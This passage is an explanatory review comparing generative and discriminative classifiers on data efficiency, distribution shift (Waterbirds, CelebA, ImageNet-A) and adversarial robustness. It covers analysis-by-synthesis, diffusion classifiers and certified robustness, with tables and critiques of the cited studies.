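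Together, the two rates suggest that naive Bayes leads while data is scarce and logistic regression overtakes it later. Ng and Jordan report that experiments on 15 small datasets support this. Xue and Titterington (2008), in *Comment on "On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers"*, ran their own experiments and simulations and doubted that the pattern is so reliable. The proof also covers only one pair of linear models. The argument for $\log n$ doesn't carry over to neural networks, because their parameters are not frequencies that one can estimate separately.

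### Text classifiers from scratch

The pattern sometimes appears in neural networks. In *Generative and Discriminative Text Classification with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Yogatama, Dyer and colleagues (2017) compared generative and discriminative LSTMs, the standard text networks before transformers, and found that the generative ones were more accurate when data was scarce.

In *Generative or Discriminative?* (2025), Kasa, Gupta and colleagues repeated the comparison with transformers. They used nine datasets of film reviews, news and tweets, and trained every model from scratch on training sets ranging from 128 examples to the full set (6,920 to 120,000, depending on the dataset). With three model sizes, five kinds of model and three random seeds, this came to 2,835 runs.

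Their discriminative model is a BERT-style encoder, which reads the whole text and outputs label probabilities. Their generative classifier is a GPT-2-style autoregressive model, which scores the text once for each label, with the label placed before the text. They also tested a text diffusion model and a masked language model, both of which learn to fill in hidden words. These two learn about the text as well as the label, but they classify by filling in a hidden label rather than by comparing likelihoods.

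| Model size | Few examples | Full training set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | All close to chance | Encoder best |
| 6 layers | Text diffusion best | Encoder ahead of text diffusion |
| 12 layers | Autoregressive and text diffusion ahead of encoder | Masked language model best |

The two regimes therefore depend on model size. One plausible reason is that a single-layer model has little capacity, and a generative objective uses most of it to predict words unrelated to the label. A 12-layer model has enough capacity to predict both those words and the label. Even at that size, another model outperforms both the plain encoder and the generative classifier on the full data.

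Kasa, Gupta and colleagues also moved the label from the start of the sequence to the end. The model then learns $p(x)$ and $p(y \mid x)$ instead of $p(x \mid y)$, and it needs only one run to classify a text. This version generally did worse than the label-first version with few examples and better with many.

With full data, the autoregressive classifier had other weaknesses. At 12 layers, its score fell by a tenth when 38% of the words were missing at random, while the encoder's score fell by that much only at 51%. *Same Text, Different Prediction* found that running a trained model at lower numerical precision changed about 1% of a generative GPT-2 classifier's labels and none of BERT's.

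None of these models were pretrained. Someone with 128 labelled examples would normally start from a network pretrained on a large amount of text, and this study doesn't show whether a generative classifier would still beat a discriminative one in that case.

### When the data contains a shortcut

Kasa, Gupta and colleagues drew their test data from the same source as their training data, while Li, Kumar and Pathak studied test data from a different source.

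One test uses CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, and asks classifiers to tell whether a person is blond. The training set contains very few blond men, so being a man predicts not being blond. A discriminative network can classify most of the photographs correctly from gender alone. Once it does so confidently, its loss on them is close to zero, and it learns almost nothing more about hair from them. It can then memorize the few exceptions. A generative classifier's objective requires it to model the hair too.

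The other four benchmarks have a similar structure. Waterbirds contains images of land birds and water birds, mostly against matching backgrounds. Camelyon17 contains tissue slides from three hospitals for training and from a fourth for testing. FMoW contains satellite images, with the test images taken later than the training images. CivilComments contains online comments in which mentions of demographic groups correlate with toxicity.

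For the images, Li, Kumar and Pathak trained diffusion models from scratch with default settings and used them as diffusion classifiers. For the comments, they trained an autoregressive model that reads the class first. (Their printed formula sets $\log p(x \mid y)$ approximately equal to the expected denoising error and omits a minus sign. Taken literally, it would pick the class with the highest error. The text makes clear that they pick the lowest.)

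The discriminative baselines included standard training and three methods meant to reduce reliance on shortcuts. Two of these give extra weight to examples on which a first network does poorly, and the third balances the classes. Nobody used knowledge of the shift to tune any model. In the table, "shifted" means accuracy on the worst-scoring group for Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, on the new hospital for Camelyon17, and on the worst region for FMoW. All figures are percentages.

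| Benchmark | Standard, in-distribution | Standard, shifted | Best discriminative, shifted | Generative, in-distribution | Generative, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 | 32.2 | 32.9 | 96.8 | 79.4 |
| CelebA | 92.4 | 50.5 | 68.9 | 91.2 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 98.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW | 51.1 | 27.5 | 31.8 | 62.8 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments | 90.6 | 53.3 | 58.1 | 79.8 | 61.4 |

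The generative classifier wins on shifted data in every comparison, but by very different margins. Its score is more than double the best competing score on Waterbirds and half a point higher on CelebA. On CivilComments it leads by 3.3 points, but its ordinary accuracy is more than ten points lower.

The last two results may arise because the generative classifier ignores how common each class is. In both datasets one class is rare. As Li, Kumar and Pathak describe the procedure, the classifier picks the class under which the input has the lowest loss. This leaves out the prior $p(y)$, so the classifier treats the classes as equally common and predicts the rare class more often than it would with the prior. That lowers average accuracy but improves accuracy on groups such as blond men. Class-balanced discriminative training has much the same effect, and it performs almost as well as the generative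 classifier on these two datasets. The results on Waterbirds, Camelyon17 and FMoW are harder to explain this way, because there the generative classifier was also more accurate on ordinary test data.

### Testing the explanation

Li, Kumar and Pathak ran several experiments to find out where the advantage comes from.

One experiment on CivilComments tracked the size of the gradient, which determines how training changes a network's parameters. It compared a minority group, toxic comments that mention Black people, with the majority. In the discriminative model, the majority's gradient soon vanished, while the minority's started high and then decayed. In the generative model, the two gradients stayed close in size and grew slightly.

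This fits the explanation, but it isn't strong evidence for it. As they point out, the generative gradient for a single example never reaches zero, because the model can always make one text more probable. Most of that gradient presumably comes from words unrelated to toxicity. The experiment shows that the generative model keeps learning from the majority, but it doesn't show what the model learns.

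A more telling test used one architecture for three objectives. They trained the same autoregressive model to predict only the label, to predict the text and then the label, or to predict the text given the label:

| What the model learns | In-distribution accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| $p(y \mid x)$ | 91.4 | 35.7 |
| $p(x)$ and $p(y \mid x)$ | 91.7 | 35.4 |
| $p(x \mid y)$ | 79.8 | 61.4 |

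If generative training helped simply by teaching the network better features of language, the middle row should have improved. It didn't. This is a surprising result, because $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$ and $p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$ are the same joint distribution, and a perfect model of either would give the same posterior. The difference must come from how real networks fall short. (Here too, the bottom row is the only one that ignores how rare toxic comments are. Balancing the classes for the other two would have made the test cleaner.)

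Model size was another possible explanation. The diffusion models had 395 million parameters, while the smallest discriminative network, a ResNet-50, had 26 million. Larger ResNets didn't help on Waterbirds or Camelyon17, and on FMoW only the step from ResNet-50 to ResNet-101 made a difference. But even ResNet-152 is several times smaller than the diffusion models, so the comparison isn't matched for size. The text experiments address this better because the discriminative encoder was larger than the generative model, with 67 million parameters compared to 42 million. Larger generative models did better on FMoW and CivilComments, but on Camelyon17 a small one beat one 5.5 times its size on the new hospital's slides.

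The diffusion models were trained from scratch, but they worked on images compressed by a network that had learned from outside data. When Li, Kumar and Pathak replaced that network with a simple linear compression fitted to each training set, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 79.4% to 61.7%. A good part of the most striking result therefore depended on the network, though 61.7% is still far above 32.9%. On Camelyon17, the simple compression was better, at 93.8%.

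Better density models also tended to be better classifiers. On CelebA, accuracy rose as the denoising loss on held-out images fell, and on Waterbirds both got worse once the model began to overfit. Sample quality mattered less, since an early checkpoint whose images had obvious flaws already reached 90% class-balanced accuracy.

### A worked example with Gaussians

To see when a generative classifier should win, Li, Kumar and Pathak turned to a problem simple enough to analyse. The label $y$ is −1 or +1, and each input has three kinds of feature:

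- a core feature, drawn from a Gaussian with mean $y$ and standard deviation $\sigma = 0.15$;
- a spurious feature, equal to $yB$ with probability 0.9 and to $-yB$ otherwise, where $B$ sets its size;
- 1,024 noise features with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.6, which have nothing to do with the label.

Li, Kumar and Pathak compared linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which fits a Gaussian to each class, with logistic regression. Each input has a core feature, which is enough on its own to classify practically every input, and a spurious feature. The spurious feature agrees with the label in 90% of inputs, called the majority group, and disagrees in the rest, called the minority group.

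The features are independent within each class, so with unlimited data each of LDA's weights is simply the difference between the class means divided by the variance:

$$w_{\text{core}} = \frac{2}{\sigma^2}, \qquad w_{\text{spurious}} = \frac{1.6\,B}{0.36\,B^2} = \frac{4.44}{B}$$

The spurious feature always has size $B$, so $B$ cancels and the feature's contribution to the LDA score always has size 4.44. The core feature is about 1 in size, so its contribution averages $2/0.15^2 = 88.9$, which outweighs the spurious feature's by twenty to one. Low variance in the core feature favours the generative method because LDA divides by the variance, giving more weight to features that hardly vary within a class.

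If $\sigma$ rises to 0.6, the core feature's average vote drops to 5.6, while the shortcut's stays at 4.4. An input from the minority group gets the wrong label whenever its core feature falls below 0.8 in the direction of the true class, which happens 37% of the time.

Logistic regression does better here. The correct vote for the spurious feature is $\ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2$, and with enough data logistic regression finds it. LDA gives the shortcut twice that because it treats a feature with only two possible values as if it were Gaussian. With unlimited data, the results work out as follows:

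| | $\sigma = 0.15$ | $\sigma = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| Average vote of the core feature | 88.9 | 5.6 |
| Vote of the shortcut under LDA | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Vote of the shortcut under logistic regression | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| LDA's minority-group accuracy | nearly 100% | 63% |
| Logistic regression's minority-group accuracy | nearly 100% | 84% |

This agrees with the experiment, where LDA did consistently worse than logistic regression at $\sigma = 0.6$, both in-distribution and on the minority group.

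Sample size also explains why LDA won at $\sigma = 0.15$, even though both methods end up near 100% in the left column. The core feature separates the training data perfectly, so many different weightings make no training errors. Among these, logistic regression without regularization moves towards the smallest weights that keep every training example a fixed distance from the boundary. The larger a feature is, the smaller the weight it needs. The core feature has size 1, but the noise in each example, taken over all 1,024 features, has length of about $0.6 \times \sqrt{1024} \approx 19$. Recognizing a training example by its particular noise therefore takes a much smaller weight than classifying it by the core feature. By a rough count, memorizing the whole training set this way takes smaller weights overall than using the core feature until the set has several hundred examples. A large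 spurious feature also needs only a small weight.

In the experiment, logistic regression relied heavily on the shortcut until it had thousands of examples. LDA gave it almost no weight with as few as 16. (LDA's general formula can't fully explain that speed, because it inverts the covariance matrix, and with fewer examples than features the estimated matrix has no inverse.)

Li, Kumar and Pathak also varied $B$ and the noise level with 32 training examples. When noise was high, LDA, the generative method, won both in-distribution and on the minority group because logistic regression overfitted. When noise was low, logistic regression won on both. In an intermediate region, logistic regression was better on average and LDA was better on the minority group. They place CelebA and CivilComments in this intermediate region, and Waterbirds and FMoW in the region where the generative method wins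 on both measures. But they base these placements on the results for each dataset and acknowledge that it is hard to say what $B$ or the noise level would be for a photograph. The example therefore can't yet be used to predict which method will win on a new dataset.

### The opposite result

Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, think the Gaussian example is unfair because it mixes the effect of the objective with the effect of the fitting procedure. LDA's parameters come from a formula, whereas logistic regression's are found step by step.

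They used almost the same data but replaced the two methods with small neural networks. The discriative network had 17,410 parameters, the generative one had 18,440, and both learned by gradient descent with the same settings. This time the discriminative network was more accurate, both overall and on the worst group, at every amount of data. As the number of noise features grew, the generative network's accuracy fell towards chance, while the discriminative network's fell only slightly. A pair of small transformers gave the same ranking. To explain this, they reverse the earlier argument and say that a model that has to account for every feature will also learn the shortcut, and then assign low probability to inputs that break the pattern.

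That removes one confound, but another remains because both generative networks describe each feature with a single Gaussian, given the label and the features before it. Within a class, the spurious feature forms two separate clumps, so these networks cannot fit it however much data they get. LDA has the same problem at $\sigma = 0.6$. The experiment shows that a generative classifier with a poor density model can depend more on a shortcut than a discriminative one of equal size, but it doesn't show what would happen with a good density model.

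Their text experiments don't have this problem, because a language model can represent any distribution over the next word. They had Claude Sonnet 3.5 rewrite film reviews in either Gen Z slang or Shakespearean English. In the training set, up to 90% of the positive reviews were in slang and up to 90% of the negative ones were in Shakespearean English. In the test set, the styles were random. At 90%, BERT and a generative GPT-2 classifier were both about 90% accurate overall. On the worst combination of style and sentiment, BERT got about 27% right and GPT-2 almost none. The two models differ in architecture and pretraining as well as in objective, so the cause of this gap is uncertain, but the generative classifier didn't avoid the shortcut.

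Kasa, Raavi and colleagues also tested on CivilComments, and their results there directly contradict those of Li, Kumar and Pathak. The generative GPT-2 classifier had lower worst-group accuracy than BERT at every size, and the smallest model misclassified every comment in its worst group. Putting the label last, which had worked so badly for Li, Kumar and Pathak, raised worst-group accuracy to 52.9% for the medium model and 54.0% for the large one.

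Model selection may explain some of this. Li, Kumar and Pathak chose among their models by class-balanced accuracy, while Kasa, Raavi and colleagues used a score that gives common classes more weight. When toxic comments are rare, such a score can favour a model that seldom predicts "toxic". CivilComments is poor evidence for either side until someone compares generative and discriminative training under both selection rules.

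### Effective robustness and ImageNet-A

A model that is more accurate in-distribution is usually more accurate on shifted data too. Effective robustness corrects for this. To measure it, researchers plot accuracy on shifted data against in-distribution accuracy for many ordinary discriminative models and fit a line. A model's effective robustness is the height of its point above that line.

Li, Kumar and Pathak found that on Waterbirds and FMoW their generative classifiers lie on the same line as the discriminative ones, but further along it, so by this measure the big win on Waterbirds doesn't count. The generative classifiers lie above the line on CelebA and CivilComments, where the missing prior might contribute, and perhaps on Camelyon17, where results are noisy. They also lie above the line on two other image datasets, whose test sets contain new varieties of each class.

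The first sign of effective robustness in a diffusion classifier came from ImageNet-A, the hard photographs on which DiT beat seven discriminative networks that had learned from the same data. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues also tested the models on two other shifted sets. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
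| DiT, 512 pixels | 79.1 | 30.2 | 66.7 | 33.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.2 | 20.8 | 69.6 | 39.9 |
| ViT-L/16 | 80.4 | 16.7 | 67.5 | 36.8 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.7 | 4.7 | 65.5 | 39.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 0.0 | 63.2 | 36.4 |

DiT beats the best competing classifier on ImageNet-A by more than nine points, even though its ordinary accuracy is lower. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues put its effective robustness at 15 to 25 points and say that no earlier approach had achieved significant effective robustness without extra training data.

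DiT has no such advantage on the other two test sets. On ImageNetV2, a new collection of photographs resembling the original test set, it does about as well as its accuracy on the original predicts. On ObjectNet, it scores below even ResNet-50.

A likely reason is how ImageNet-A was built. Its makers kept only photographs that a ResNet-50 had got wrong, hence the zero in the table. Suppose two classifiers are each right 75% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated. On the photographs that the first gets wrong, it scores 0% by construction and the second still scores 75%. The second scores higher because it makes different mistakes, not because it is more robust. Other discriminative networks tend to share mistakes with ResNet-50, and a diffusion classifier may share fewer. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues raise this possibility themselves.

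DiT's lead on ImageNet-A also depends on resolution. At 256 pixels it scored 20.0%, slightly below ViT-B/16. That is still high for a model with an ordinary accuracy of 77.5%, but DiT beats the best competing model only at 512 pixels.

### Stronger rivals

Most of the discriminative networks compared with generative classifiers so far are old designs, and many had no pretraining. Li, Kumar and Pathak tested the effect of pretraining, but only with one modest network on one dataset. They took a ResNet-50 pretrained to classify ImageNet and trained it further on CelebA. It improved, but didn't reach the generative classifier's effective robustness.

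In *Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification*, Sudakov, Babenko and Baranchuk (2026) run a broader test with newer designs. They also introduce a generative classifier built on RandAR, an autoregressive model that can predict the pieces of an image in any order. For each class, the classifier averages the image's log-likelihood over 20 random orders. On ImageNet it was more accurate than DiT and up to 25 times faster.

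Strictly, the likelihood is the average of the probabilities, and the average of their logarithms is only a lower bound on the log-likelihood. Yet the bound gave 81.3% accuracy, compared with 76.0% for the direct estimate. Sudakov and colleagues suggest that the bound works better because it matches the training objective. A simpler reason may be that the probabilities can differ by many orders of magnitude, so the most favourable ordering can dominate their average and the other 19 hardly count.

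They then repeated three of Li, Kumar and Pathak's benchmarks with transformers throughout, training all of them from scratch. The next table gives accuracy on shifted data, in percent, for their larger models, next to the best ResNet from the earlier study:

| Benchmark | Standard vision transformer | Best discriminative transformer | DiT | RandAR | Best ResNet (Li, Kumar and Pathak) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
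| Camelyon17 | 53.8 | 67.7 | 52.5 | 76.3 | 78.3 |
| CelebA | 35.9 | 45.3 | 59.6 | 63.9 | 68.9 |
| FMoW | 14.0 | 14.0 | 27.4 | 27.3 | 31.8 |

Among transformers, the generative classifiers usually win, often by a lot. The exception is DiT on Camelyon17, which does no better than standard training, although the diffusion model in the earlier study led by 12.5 points there. The old ResNets in the last column match or beat every transformer in the table, including the generative ones, though small gaps between the two studies mean little because their details differ. Vision transformers are known to do poorly when trained from scratch on small datasets. On these benchmarks, the choice of architecture can therefore matter as much as the choice between generative and discriminative training.

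On ImageNet, with over a million training images, a newer rival does change the result. DINOv2 first learns without labels, by training a network to give similar descriptions to different views of the same picture. A simple linear classifier on top of those descriptions then predicts the label. Sudakov and colleagues trained it, like the other models, on ImageNet alone. In percent, for the largest version of each:

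| Test set | DINOv2 | DiT | RandAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.7 | 77.2 | 81.3 |
| ImageNet-A | 34.5 | 15.3 | 23.3 |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, toys and other renditions) | 48.6 | 40.2 | 53.0 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 35.4 | 36.7 | 45.9 |

All of these models worked at 256 pixels. The discriminative model now leads by 11 points on ImageNet-A, the test set where results first suggested a generative advantage. RandAR leads on renditions and sketches, where the object's colour and texture change but its outline stays much the same.

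## Are generative classifiers harder to fool with small changes to the input?

An attacker who can inspect a neural network can compute how its answer depends on each pixel, then change the pixels slightly in the most damaging direction. The resulting image, called an adversarial example, looks almost the same to a person but gets the wrong label. Unlike the changes in tests of distribution shift, these are chosen to mislead the classifier. A generative classifier might be harder to fool this way, because the attacker would have to make the whole image more likely under the wrong class than under the right one.

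Researchers measure the size of a change in several ways:

- $L_2$ is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squared changes;
- $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value, so a small $L_\infty$ change can touch every pixel;
- $L_0$ is the number of pixels changed.

The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns to correctly label adversarial examples generated during training. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) used it to reach over 89% accuracy under attack on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR-10.

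### Analysis by synthesis

The generative alternative comes from the study of vision. In *Vision as Bayesian Inference*, Yuille and Kersten (2006) treat seeing as inferring which objects produced an image, an idea they trace to Hermann von Helmholtz. Trying every arrangement of objects would take far too long, so they propose analysis by synthesis. Simple features such as edges suggest a few candidates, and a generative model of each candidate is then tested on how much of the image it can reproduce.

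In one example, the edges suggest an E, an F or a set of parallel bars. The system selects the F because it explains almost all the features. In another, a face detector mistakes tree bark for a face, and the generative models reject the face because a model of the tree explains the bark better. A few misleading features can suggest a wrong candidate, but that candidate must also explain the rest of the picture.

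Yuille and Kersten point out that Bayesian inference doesn't require this procedure. A classifier with only ten possible answers can check them all and skip the suggestions.

### One model for each digit

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, did this for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in images of 28 by 28 pixels. Their classifier, ABS (for analysis by synthesis), works as follows:

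1. Train ten variational autoencoders, each on the images of one digit.
2. For a new image, try 8,000 random hidden codes $z$ in each autoencoder and keep the best.
3. Improve that code with 50 steps of gradient descent.
4. Compare the ten final scores and pick the digit with the highest.

The score for digit $c$ is an approximate ELBO:

$$\ell_c(x) = \max_z\left[-\frac{\left\|G_c(z) - x\right\|^2}{2\sigma^2} - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(q_z \,\|\, p(z)\right)\right] + C$$

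Here $G_c(z)$ is the image that the decoder produces from the code $z$, and $q_z$ is a Gaussian of fixed width around $z$. As in the usual ELBO, the second term penalizes unusual codes. The encoder is a network that an attacker can fool, so Schott and colleagues use it only in training.

To see why small changes have little effect, let $a$ be the best reconstruction under the right digit and $b$ the best under a rival. Leaving out the penalty on codes, the right digit wins as long as the image is closer to $a$ than to $b$. If the attacker adds a change $\delta$ and the reconstructions stay the same, the right digit's lead becomes

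$$\|x+\delta-b\|^2 - \|x+\delta-a\|^2 = \|x-b\|^2 - \|x-a\|^2 - 2\,\delta\cdot(b-a)$$

Only the part of $\delta$ that points from $a$ towards $b$ reduces the lead. For a 4 and a 9, this part is ink that closes the top of the 4. Specks elsewhere make both reconstructions worse by the same amount, so they leave the lead unchanged. The attacker therefore has to make the 4 look more like a 9, whereas a pattern that resembles neither digit can greatly change a discriminative network's output.

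In practice the search runs again on the altered image and may find new reconstructions. But a change of length $\varepsilon$ can move the image at most $\varepsilon$ further from the right digit's reconstruction and at most $\varepsilon$ closer to anything the rival digit's decoder can produce. If those distances start at $d_y$ and $d_c$, the label cannot flip until $\varepsilon$ reaches $(d_c - d_y)/2$. When they include the penalty on codes, Schott and colleagues calculate an average guaranteed $L_2$ distance of 0.69, assuming the search finds the best code.

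### Results on digits

They ran many attacks on each model and counted an image as correctly classified only if every attack failed. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and accuracies are in percent:

| Model | No attack | $L_2$ up to 1.5 | $L_\infty$ up to 0.3 | Up to 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1 | 8 | 0 | 19 |
| Ordinary network, rounded pixels | 98.5 | 3 | 64 | 38 |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9 | 53 | 22 | 34 |
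| Adversarial training ($L_\infty$) | 98.8 | 35 | 88 | 0 |
| ABS | 99.0 | 80 | 8 | 78 |
| ABS, rounded pixels | 99.0 | 39 | 77 | 82 |

ABS does very well when the change has a small $L_2$ length or affects only a few pixels. When every pixel can change by up to 0.3, its accuracy falls to 8%, largely because its score measures straight-line distance. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 gives an $L_2$ length of $0.3 \times \sqrt{784} = 8.4$, and a change of length 2.3 or less is enough to fool ABS on half the test images.

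Rounding each pixel to black or white raises the 8% accuracy to 77%. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or white already, so rounding removes a change of 0.3. Rounding also raises an ordinary network's accuracy from 0% to 64%, so much of the improvement doesn't come from generative modelling. But an attacker can now flip a pixel completely by pushing it just past the halfway point, and $L_2$ accuracy falls to 39%.

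The nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training image, also beats adversarial training on $L_2$. Comparing an image with examples of each class seems to give some protection even without a learned density.

The adversarial examples for ABS often look like something between two digits, as expected from the geometry. But the search in step 3 also prevents an attacker from computing exact gradients, and Schott and colleagues acknowledge that this may give ABS an unfair advantage. The attack they designed specifically for ABS needed a median $L_2$ change of 2.7, while a general-purpose attack with estimated gradients needed only 2.4, and a better attack might need even less.

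### From digits to photographs

ABS reached only 54% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images in a preliminary test. *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (Li, Bradshaw and Sharma, 2019) tests "deep Bayes" classifiers, which also use variational autoencoders. These classifiers keep the encoder and average over ten sampled codes, which is much faster than ABS's search. The fully generative versions also did poorly on CIFAR-10, staying below 50%, so the main test with photographs used only airplanes and frogs.

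On those two classes, four generative classifiers kept between 67% and 84% accuracy against a standard gradient attack with an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.05, and were generally more robust than the discriminative models. On MNIST with a limit of 0.3, the best of them kept 31% accuracy against one gradient attack and 5% against a close variant of it, so measured robustness depended heavily on the attack.

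Li, Bradshaw and Sharma checked whether their classifiers resisted attacks only by hiding useful gradients. If so, attacks that don't use the classifier's gradients should have worked better than attacks that do, but they worked worse. The classifiers could also reject inputs with low likelihood. This caught many successful attacks on digits once the changes were large, but on the airplanes and frogs it missed attacks that changed the image visibly.

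To handle all ten CIFAR-10 classes, they modelled the internal features of a discriminative network, VGG16, instead of pixels. The resulting classifier was about 90% accurate on unaltered images and more robust than VGG16 alone. But, as with the Gaussian Diffusion Classifier, the likelihood it computes is of another network's features, not of the images.

A year later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, designed an attack for each of thirteen published defences, including this one, and substantially lowered the accuracy of all thirteen. Nearly all the original papers had already tried attacks adapted to their own defence, but had not adapted them well enough. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the original tests hadn't established the reported robustness, not that the underlying ideas are worthless.

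### Diffusion classifiers under attack

Diffusion models solved the accuracy problem. In *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023) attacked a diffusion classifier that correctly classifies 93.6% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images.

They first work out what an ideal diffusion model would do with a finite set of labelled images. For each class, it would compare the input with a weighted average of that class's stored images, giving the nearest ones the most weight. This is a soft version of the nearest-neighbour classifier, and it kept 100% accuracy under attack. However, they define the ideal model as the one with the lowest error on the training and test images together, which makes the result less impressive. A slightly altered test image is still very close to its original, which the model has stored under the correct label.

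The real diffusion classifier was 35.9% accurate under attacks that could change every value by up to 8/255. Its denoising error on adversarial examples was much higher than the ideal model's, which suggested that the attacks moved images to places where the model estimates likelihood badly. Chen, Dong and colleagues therefore added likelihood maximization before classification. This adjusts the image in five small steps, by at most 8/255 per value, to lower the denoising error without using a label. Accuracy under attack rose to 75.7%.

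These are some of the results on 512 test images, in percent. The spatial attack shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their values:

| Method | No attack | $L_\infty$ up to 8/255 | $L_2$ up to 0.5 | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training ($L_\infty$) | 93.4 | 70.9 | 69.7 | 2.9 |
| Adversarial training ($L_2$) | 95.9 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 5.1 |
| Earlier score-based generative classifier | 95.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
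| Diffusion classifier | 93.6 | 35.9 | 77.0 | 93.6 |
| With likelihood maximization | 89.9 | 75.7 | 82.0 | 89.5 |

Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of change used in training, while the diffusion classifier with likelihood maximization does well in every column. (The adversarially trained networks in the table also learned from images that a diffusion model had generated, so generative models help both sides.)

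The spatial column is somewhat suspect because the plain diffusion classifier has exactly the same accuracy there as with no attack, so the attack apparently never succeeded. The classifier may be immune to such changes, but the attack may also have been poorly suited to it.

### How noise and cost can flatter a defence

Accuracy under attack is an upper limit on true robustness, because a better attack could lower it. Most attacks repeatedly follow the gradient, the direction in which the classifier's error grows fastest. If the classifier draws fresh noise on each run, that direction keeps changing, and the attacker's steps partly cancel out. The attack can then fail even though a small change to the input would fool the classifier. Averaging the gradient over many draws helps, but it requires many times more computation.

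Diffusion defences run a large network many times per image, and computing an exact gradient through all those runs takes a great deal of memory. Testers may therefore settle for fewer images, weaker attacks or approximate gradients. Mei, Dong and Xu (2024), in *Efficient Image-to-Image Diffusion Classifier for Adversarial Robustness*, say that the heavy computation makes full testing under strong attacks difficult. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) makes the same point about noise and gradients, and cites a broad evaluation that found that the gains from diffusion models had been overestimated.

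DiffPure adds noise to an image, removes the noise with a diffusion model and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. When Chen, Dong and colleagues attacked it using exact gradients averaged over ten draws of the noise, its accuracy was 44.5%, down from the 71.3% originally reported.

They ran similar checks on their own classifier. Its gradients hardly varied between runs, and averaging them over five or ten draws did not make the attack stronger. With one step of likelihood maximization, using exact gradients lowered accuracy only from 69.9% to 69.5%. But the version that scored 75.7% uses five steps, and computing an exact gradient through all five needed too much memory, so they tested it with approximate gradients.

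Much like the defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke, the method behind the 75.7% has had careful tests by its own designers but no attack designed for it by outsiders. Nobody seems to have published such an attack in 2025 or 2026. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that the competitive models on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, still rely on adversarial training. The paper uses diffusion models to improve that training, which adds no computation when the classifier runs.

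### What can be proved

A proof of robustness avoids the problem of weak attacks. In *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) certify images by calculating a radius around each one within which no change can flip the predicted label.

Their argument for the plain diffusion classifier rests on the noise. The denoising error is an average over Gaussian noise, and such an average can change only gradually as the image moves, however erratic the network itself is. If no class probability can change by more than $L$ per unit of distance, a lead of $p_A - p_B$ over the runner-up guarantees the label up to a radius of

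$$R = \frac{p_A - p_B}{2L}$$

The average radius on CIFAR-10 was 0.156 in $L_2$ distance. A change of that size, spread evenly over the image's 3,072 values, shifts each value by less than one step of brightness out of 255.

To certify larger changes, they use randomized smoothing. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to thousands of copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes a vote. If the winner's share is at least $p_A$ and no other class's share exceeds $p_B$, the radius is

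$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard Gaussian's cumulative distribution. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and shares of 90% and 10%, the radius is 0.64. (Because the shares are estimates, the guarantee holds with high statistical confidence rather than certainty.)

Any classifier can be smoothed, but most do badly on the noisy images this requires. Diffusion models are trained on noisy images, so Chen, Dong and colleagues derived an ELBO for noisy images and used it to classify the noisy copies of each input. On CIFAR-10 this certified the correct label for 82.2% of images at radius 0.25, 70.7% at 0.5, 54.5% at 0.75 and 38.2% at 1.0. The best earlier method, which denoises the copies and passes them to a discriminative classifier, reached 76.6% at 0.25 and 37.4% at 1.0. The new method took up to a billion network runs per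 image.

These certificates don't confirm the 75.7%, because they apply to the smoothed classifier, and a change of 8/255 to every value has an $L_2$ length of 1.74, well beyond the largest radius reported.

### Modelling or noise?

In the most informative experiment, reported in an appendix to their 2023 paper, Chen, Dong and colleagues trained a diffusion network to separate the classes with cross-entropy, the usual discriminative objective, instead of training it to denoise. The network still classified by comparing denoising errors on noisy images. It reached 82.5% accuracy on unaltered test images and 0% under attack, and the images it generated looked like noise. Noise and heavy computation were therefore not enough to stop the attacks, and the network also had to be good at denoising to resist them.

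Modelling the input isn't enough for robustness either. The earlier score-based classifier in the table is similar to the diffusion classifier and also models $p(x \mid y)$, but it scored 0% under every attack. It computes the likelihood by integration instead of averaging denoising errors. The two models differ in other ways, but the result fits the proof, in which averaging over noise keeps the score from changing abruptly.

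When likelihood maximization is applied before a classifier, randomness matters much more for an ordinary discriminative network than for a diffusion classifier. At each step, the method can average over all noise levels or pick one at random. For the discriminative network, accuracy under $L_\infty$ attack was 2.3% with averaging and 71.7% with random selection. For the diffusion classifier, it was 73.2% and 80.1%. Chen, Dong and colleagues think random selection smooths away the small regions where attacks succeed. Random selection may also make the method harder to attack with approximate gradients, and these tests can't fully separate the two explanations.

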